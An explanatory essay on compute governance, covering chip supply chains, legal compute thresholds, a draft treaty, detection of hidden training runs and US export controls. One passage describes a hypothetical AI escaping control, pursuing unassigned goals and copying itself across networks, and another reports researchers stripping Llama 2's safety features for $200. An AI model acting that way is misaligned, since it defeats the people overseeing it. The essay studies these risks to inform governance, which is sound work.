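# Overseeing AI computing power as a middle path between laissez-faire and mass surveillance

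## What would it mean to oversee computing power instead of people?

Compute governance is AI policy that works through hardware. Its supporters want governments to track advanced AI chips, the datacenters that hold them and the very large computations that produce the most capable AI systems, and to attach legal duties to them. They present it as a middle path between leaving AI development to companies and markets and watching whole populations closely enough to stop anyone who sets out to misuse a dangerous technology. Governments have already taken some steps in this direction. In October 2022 the United States cut off sales of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and a year later President Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training projects, though that order has since been rescinded.

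### Chips, training and inference

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. Compute means the computing power that trains or runs AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. Most current systems are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In a training run, the hardware repeatedly passes data through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and slightly adjusts the parameters. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

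*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes that training achieves 30 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would need more than 2,000 years, and 20,000 chips would need about 39 days. At the paper's price of roughly $5.60 per chip-hour, the training would cost around $100 million. A cluster of that size draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

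Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise, because more compute kept yielding more capable models. The computation a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so developers had to buy far more chips. This is why frontier training now takes place in large industrial buildings.

Inference takes up most AI compute because popular services run so many copies of a model at once. Nvidia and Amazon have both put its share of their workloads at 80 percent or more. But a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, so someone could easily run one in secret, even though a frontier training run is hard to hide.

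AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors in AI datacenters, with a share that Sastry and colleagues put above 90 percent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the capacity that other developers rent. The chain therefore has several chokepoints, which are stages that nearly everyone must pass through and few parties control. The market shares date from 2023 or earlier and could shift. In 2022, AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chip production and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

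### What "rogue" covers

People who worry about "rogue AI" may have any of three dangers in mind, and each leaves a different trace in hardware.

Building a powerful system without adequate precautions takes a frontier training run. Only a few companies can do one, and an inspector could find the places where they do it.

A malicious user who wants to cause mass harm may need very little hardware if somebody else has already trained the model. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one processor to strip the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, which means anyone can download its parameters. The modified model answered harmful requests in the vast majority of cases, and an inspector of large datacenters would not have noticed the work.

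The remaining danger is a system that escapes control, pursues goals nobody gave it and perhaps copies itself from network to network like a computer worm. This could start inside the developer's company before any release, since a model in internal use may have access to private code and even its own weights. Oversight of compute might detect the training run that produces such a system, but once copies are running on other people's machines, the problem looks much more like that of a malicious user.

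Most industries regulate harmful uses of a product, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that a regulator could find every copy of an AI model, particularly after a theft or a public release. This is the main argument for acting at the training stage.

### Leaving development alone

The case for laissez-faire starts from the history of computing. Anyone may write and run a program without asking permission, and Sastry and colleagues grant that this "permissionless" quality explains much of the growth digital technology has brought. They also report a sceptic's worry that a threshold that is high now would later cover a good part of the industry, as ordinary firms use more compute.

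The economics rests on a belief that Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is the belief that technology is extremely unlikely ever to offer capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with policing as limited as it is now. Someone who believes this can leave basic research unrestricted and ban particular products that are obviously harmful, such as asbestos or leaded petrol. Nielsen implicitly believed it for most of his life but now has doubts. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious and decline to argue for it.

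In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author accepts that some technologies look dangerous in advance, but doubts that governments would steer technology well even with perfect foresight, since almost every country keeps farm subsidies that economists have long known to be wasteful. The author would rather leave the choices to many individuals, because competition limits their mistakes and other people's different choices offset them. The author suggests that cheap vaccines and protective equipment could replace surveillance as a defence against an engineered virus. A commenter answered that a dangerous technology may need only one use in one place, whereas a defence may have to operate everywhere and all the time. That seems right, and it is a problem for the essay's position, because spreading decisions across many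 people softens the average mistake but raises the chance that someone makes the worst one.

### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the opposite extreme, mass surveillance, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His example is "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. The method would eventually have become known, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and no state could have collected all the glass.

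The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

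- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even those crimes that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

If a weapon of mass destruction were easy to make, these premises would lead almost directly to a need for surveillance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which means over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Punishment would not deter them, and confiscation would fail because the ingredients are everywhere. The state would have to intercept each of them during preparation, and since it would not know who they are, it would have to watch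 everybody.

Bostrom imagines a system in which each citizen wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. Suspicious footage goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

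Press coverage treated Bostrom's paper as a proposal for mass surveillance. Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, reported on his April 2019 TED talk under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, but the article also includes his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper, Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question. He says it gives a considerable reason for stronger surveillance, but he also lists serious dangers, including that despots could become safe from rebellion, and he doesn't judge the overall balance. He is not quite neutral, though. A monitoring system would take years to build, and a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, so a society that waits for proof may act too late. Bostrom admits that a system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", but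 he thinks the risk might still be worth accepting.

One criticism of this reasoning comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who points out in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual can grow. Oppression radicalises people, so surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism could enlarge the group it is meant to suppress, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. His main illustration is Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the Cultural Revolution turns an astrophysicist against the human race. He does not estimate how often real regimes have had that effect, so this feedback is plausible, but its strength is unknown. He would rather have researchers map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them.

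In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a political objection. Somebody has to decide what threatens "humanity" and which emergency measures the threat justifies. They fear that a global security elite would make these decisions within the existing hierarchy of states and present its own interests as everyone's. The objection applies to any power that people justify by the risk of catastrophe, so it covers power over chips as well as mass surveillance.

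### The middle position

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone applies only if the dangerous ingredients are widely available. Where they are scarce, he thinks restricting materials and equipment can work very well against some threats. For example, a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories need not own the machines. He adds that such measures protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while. A good deal therefore depends on whether advanced AI is more like "easy nukes," whose ingredients would be easy to get, or like real nuclear weapons.

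Sastry and colleagues place it nearer the real ones because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on each of these four properties, using their own judgment rather than measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
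| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Frontier clusters are detectable because they are so large. Each needs a building the size of several football fields, with the power and cooling of a heavy industrial plant. By one estimate, there were only about 140 datacenters in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Satellites can find most such buildings, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing, and most large datacenters hold general-purpose hardware. To learn more, a regulator needs reports from the owners, and these begin to raise privacy questions.

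Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Algorithms lack these properties. The American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, and today a published algorithm can be copied for free.

A regulator can also count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. A law can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which duties begin. Nobody can measure a researcher's talent this way, and trying to govern talent would conflict with freedom of thought and association. A compute threshold only approximates danger, though. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth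 of what GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to cover specialised models of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

The fourth property strengthens the others, since a rule that binds a few suppliers reaches nearly every large buyer. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, another scarce input that states track from mine to plant. By one measure chips look easier to control, because some stages of the chip supply chain have a single firm, while each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips emit no radiation for border guards to detect. The analogy fails more seriously once a model is public, because anyone who downloads its weights can skip the training run, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium.

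### Aguirre's claim about privacy

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre draws a bolder conclusion from the supply chain. He proposes hard limits on computation to prevent superintelligence, by which he means AI so far beyond human ability that nobody could control it. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he equates to roughly 100,000 H100 chips. Reporting requirements would begin at 10²⁵ FLOP or about 1,000 chips.

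He says that a worldwide cap would not need "privacy-shattering surveillance", although he concedes that it sounds as if it would. He argues that so few companies make the relevant hardware that their cooperation is enough to verify compliance. The chips would send measurements of their own use without giving anyone direct access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the software to check that it records nothing else.

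This is persuasive for very large systems, at least while the supply chain stays as it is. But Aguirre describes the cap as far from a full solution to AI governance, and it would do little about a malicious user with a small model. It also presupposes that the United States and China have each decided against building superintelligence. He expects the limits to become harder to keep, because a fixed cap will cover smaller clusters, and perhaps even single processors, as hardware gets faster, while better algorithms may force the cap down. Either change would subject more people to the system, weakening its appeal, which is that it affects so few. He acknowledges that within one country the arrangement "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", though he prefers this to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself.

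The researchers who made the case for compute governance also warn about it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of a longer study, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword" that can serve safety but can also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They add that "some things are better ungoverned". They also disclose that several co-authors work at OpenAI and say that suspicion of bias is healthy.

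The longer study warns that a record of someone's computing can expose their private life, since health, politics and friendship all pass through computers. It adds that central files on who owns what would attract spies, and that companies might capture the regulator and turn its powers against competitors. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to exclude consumer hardware and non-AI chips, reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, review thresholds at least once a year, and limit by statute what officials may demand. Such narrow oversight will miss some dangers. People might one day train dangerous models on linked gaming processors, for example, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments may then have to rely more on other tools.

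### Three tests

These disputes raise three questions about any mechanism, whether it is a reporting rule, an export control or a lock inside a chip.

Whether overseeing computing power would catch a danger depends on the danger. A computing threshold that reveals a reckless developer's training run may miss a $200 modification of a public model, and it may not help at all once an escaped system is running on stolen computing power.

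The intrusiveness of compute oversight depends on whom it monitors and what it records. A sales ledger at one chip manufacturer and a log of every program that a cloud customer runs are both forms of compute oversight, but they differ greatly in how much they intrude. The number of firms monitored can also grow over time, since a limit that covers a dozen firms this year may cover thousands once the same computing capacity costs less.

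Whoever reads the records, sets the threshold and decides when to refuse or switch off a computation holds the control. Aguirre notes that chips could require signatures from several authorities, so that none could act alone. Sastry and colleagues note that sharing a veto restrains a lone actor but also gives each holder the power to block everyone else.

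## Which training runs can regulators see, and what must they look at?

The compute thresholds now in force in Europe and California rely on developers to report themselves. A company estimates how much computation its model took and notifies the authority if the total exceeds the legal threshold. Nobody has to inspect a datacenter or a chip's records. Stricter proposals, especially agreements between rival states, could not rely on that much trust, so researchers have started to test whether an outsider can recognise a training run from physical measurements.

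### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's published text of *Article 51* still had this figure on 27 July 2026. The article requires the Commission to change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The developer may argue that its model is weaker than expected for the computing power used to train it, and if the Commission agrees, these duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold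 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A few days before these powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The law may also cover models that a company keeps to itself, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Those would include any system that escapes control before its release.

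The Commission explained how to count training computation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, developers should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data, even discarded samples. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties than the 10²⁵ threshold does, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

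American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and on their cybersecurity and risk management practices, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California used the same threshold in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, as the law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

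New York's RAISE Act also covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A revenue test exempts universities and small firms, but it also exempts a laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue, which could train a model just as dangerous as a large company's.

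### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has drafted a far stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval beforehand, and smaller runs would not. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist.

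The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters and to submit a register of every chip's type and location, with serial numbers where they exist. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an undeclared cluster below the hardware limit would be of little use for a forbidden run.

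Inspectors would examine much more than chips. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would hand over all its training code and give supervised access to all its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and each would have to approve the run in writing. The draft gives private material some protection by requiring officials to log access to data and barring inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. But training data can contain medical records and trade secrets, which a foreign government's inspector could still read.

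The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous systems with less computation. Inspectors would enforce this by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers, which extends oversight from machines to people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They concede that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends, but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because a successful company might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

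Control would rest with the United States and China, which would form the first executive council and each hold a veto. Other states might join later. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### What it takes to reach a threshold

The Commission's formula for turning hardware into FLOP is simple. The total, C, is the number of chips multiplied by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak it achieves:

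C = N × L × H × U

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a developer would need about 32,500 chips to finish in 90 days. The total rises to 94 million chip-hours at 30 percent utilisation and falls to 56 million at 50 percent, the rate the Commission uses in its examples. The table applies the 40 percent rate to each threshold.

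| Training compute | Where the line applies | H100 chip-hours | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York, the revoked federal order | 70 million | 32,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 7 million | 3,250 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty, ban | 700,000 | 325 |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, general-purpose model | 70,000 | 33 |
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty, approval | 7,000 | 3 |

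At $5.60 per chip-hour, the price that Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $390 million. A bill analysis for the California Legislature likewise describes the companies covered by SB 53 as spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. Even at the European threshold, where a run would cost about $39 million at the same price, the Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the models came from "a handful of companies". The draft treaty would reach many more organisations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the treaty's hardware limit.

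The high thresholds cover few organisations because few want to spend that much on one model. Chips are no longer scarce enough to explain this. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, enough for some 600 clusters of 32,500. Many cloud companies and governments could therefore exceed the 10²⁶ threshold if they chose to, and the number of organisations covered could rise quickly even before falling training costs bring in smaller firms.

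### Finding large sites

A regulator who suspects an unreported training run must first find the building where it is taking place. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the methods for finding it into physical detection and information gathering.

Satellites can photograph a large cluster's cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a datacenter from other large buildings, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. Grid operators can look for unusual power consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

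Their figure gives a rough idea of whether satellites could detect training runs at the legal thresholds. A cluster that finished a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days would draw over 30 megawatts, so a satellite should find it. A cluster that finished a 10²⁵ FLOP run in the same time would draw only about 3 megawatts. European officials would therefore need other evidence to catch a developer who failed to report a run just above their 10²⁵ threshold, unless the run took place in a larger datacenter they already knew about.

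Purchase records are often more useful than photographs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI also used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate individual facilities, but these held only 15 percent of the total. That survey covered the largest sites and relied on public sources, so a government with customs data, informants and the power to demand answers should do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, enough for several very large clusters.

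Officials learn almost nothing about customers from this kind of search. They can use a sales ledger and a photograph of a cooling tower to identify a building's owner and the number of chips the owner bought. The search would intrude more on privacy if a lower threshold sent investigators to small hidden sites, which look like ordinary buildings.

### Telling training from inference

Officials who know where the chips are still need to know what they are used for. A datacenter may use 50,000 chips to serve a chatbot, which no threshold forbids, but the same chips could train a new model.

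Training and inference leave different physical traces. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then stop to combine their results before the next step. In inference, different batches of requests don't have to wait for each other. The chips in a training cluster therefore tend to work and pause together, which can cause large swings in power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, the site's power consumption could jump by tens of megawatts in an instant.

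Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training with a single power meter on the building's supply. During training, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. The exact rate drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal.

They solved this with a method physicists use to search for faint gravitational waves. The program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 different frequencies in each frame. It then finds the highest-scoring path through these frequencies from frame to frame. A path gains points for following strong oscillations and loses points for each jump in frequency. Training produces a strong oscillation whose frequency changes slowly,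 so a path that follows it scores well. Inference produces scattered fluctuations that no smooth path can follow for long.

On simulated data, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A standard fixed-frequency test caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, but at one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

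With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, an honest inference site would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over time, which cuts the rate to about 0.1 percent for a whole day. They also tested operators who deliberately disguise their work. The most effective disguise hid up to 73 percent of windows, yet the cumulative test still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise also made the operator use 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for frontier models.

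All these detection rates come from a simulation. Its training half is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real traces. The program also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so some innocent work, such as large batches of inference, could trigger it. I think the most serious gap for a regulator is that the meter does not measure FLOP.

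It can reveal that a site is training something, but not how much computing power the training uses, which is what every law and proposal regulates. A site permitted to do small runs would show the same kind of line as a site that broke the rules.

The meter reveals very little about customers. Its owner sees one series of numbers for the whole building, with no code, data or names, and cannot separate one tenant's work from another's. The numbers do show when the site is busy, which might be useful to a competitor.

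Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips. Rahman works at the institute that drafted the treaty, which would depend on such a technique. Nvidia's chips already report nine physical quantities, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic in and out, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the work. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They taught a program to recognise training from patterns in the readings.

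The program classified 98.2 percent of cases correctly and did nearly as well with only five seconds of readings. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training, so a provider that checked 10,000 chips with no training on them could expect some 300 false alarms. In tests on unfamiliar workloads, including deliberately disguised ones, its accuracy on the hardest fell to between 43 and 87 percent. It also did badly on datacenter chips when it had been trained only on consumer chips. The largest test machines had eight processors, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

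The readings are useful only if they are genuine. A cloud company can take them from its own machines without trusting the customer. If the regulator suspects the company itself, it needs chips with hardware-enabled mechanisms that prevent the owner from falsifying the readings. The building's power meter avoids this problem because the inspector owns it.

One advantage of chip readings for enforcing a threshold is that they show how many chips were training and for how long. With the Commission's formula, an official could then work out the most FLOP those chips could have performed. But the same detail makes the readings more intrusive. Although they contain no model weights or training data, a cloud company knows who rents each chip, so it could compile a record of when every customer trains. More detailed readings would expose more. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that used 24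 deeper performance counters to tell types of inference apart with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE slows the work far too much for continuous use, but it shows that a monitor built for one purpose could later be used for others.

At declared sites, inspectors could supplement these two techniques by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring network traffic and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a combination to be enough, mainly because inspectors who remain unsure could cut the power to the whole site. Cutting the power is a reliable last resort, but a disruptive one if the site also serves hospitals or banks.

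### Does FLOP measure danger?

A regulator could measure every training run's compute correctly and still watch the wrong models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two before because their developers had better data and methods. She concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are short-sighted and likely to fail.

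The European Commission's own examples support part of her case. One model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while another with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10²², because the smaller one processed about eleven times as much text. Training compute depends on model size and the amount of data, and neither measures harm. The Commission would not treat a program that only plays chess or forecasts the weather as general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and says it may adopt other criteria later.

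Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is a crude measure, and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what precautions a developer must take. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider can check it, whereas tests of dangerous abilities have to wait until a model exists. Scher and colleagues use compute in their treaty for the same reason. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

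This defence works better for the European law than for the treaty. In Europe, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold must do some tests and paperwork, and can contest the classification. The treaty would ban the same model unless officials granted an exception, so the threshold would determine which models are banned by default, not just which ones get scrutiny. The treaty's drafters accept this because they think allowing one dangerous model could be fatal.

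Missing dangerous models below the threshold is harder to defend, because the threshold doesn't alert regulators to them. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after somebody has noticed it. The guidelines also don't count the parent model's training when a developer distils a large system into a small one. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need another law.

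## How well have controls on the supply of AI chips held?

The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China since October 2022, which makes this the longest real test of a hardware chokepoint. The controls are meant to hold back a rival state, not to stop rogue AI, and they don't limit how many chips a reckless developer in California can buy. Still, they offer the best evidence so far of how well a government can withhold chips from buyers who badly want them.

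### From lithography machine to finished chip

A buyer who cannot import AI chips may try to make them, so the United States and its allies restrict several stages of the supply chain. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and American rules cover many other chipmaking tools. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips with older equipment, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the equipment controls make this more expensive at the scale AI needs.

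A Chinese company could avoid that problem by sending its design to a foundry abroad, a factory that makes chips for other firms. American rules therefore require foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted datacenter chip unless its designer has approved status or other evidence rebuts the presumption. Controls have not always blocked this route. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists Huawei chips manufactured by TSMC among China's sources of computing power.

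AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The United States controls exports of this memory separately from processors, and in 2025 China had almost no domestic supply. Chinese chip designers also still rely on design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

Most of these goods never enter the United States. The US government regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For instance, TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, but the rule lets American officials forbid its shipment to Shanghai.

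### Four years of changes

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department closed that gap, and Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales too. It reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but Beijing then began to restrict the imports itself.

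The H200, a much stronger chip, went through a similar cycle. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January the Commerce Department began to review applications one by one. The US government charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States and approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. But in July 2026 the head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

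Beijing was now the obstacle to deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it admitted the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each.

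In the same month, America issued its tightest chip rule in years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned customers. The rule also limits Chinese companies' rental of chips in overseas datacenters, narrows the ways a foundry can clear a suspect design, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's unenforced plan for worldwide licensing.

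American policy on which AI chips China may buy has changed direction at least four times since April 2025, usually for reasons of trade and diplomacy. A control meant to prevent a catastrophe could hardly work if officials kept offering exemptions in trade talks.

### Estimates of smuggling

In 2023 smuggling looked like a minor problem. CNAS (2023) gave a best guess that hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Large smuggling operations seem to have begun soon after the rules tightened in October. The policy analyst Gregory Allen found no public evidence of any before then, but industry sources told him that several were running by early 2024, according to his *Written Testimony* to a House committee.

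CNAS estimated that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated that the total through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

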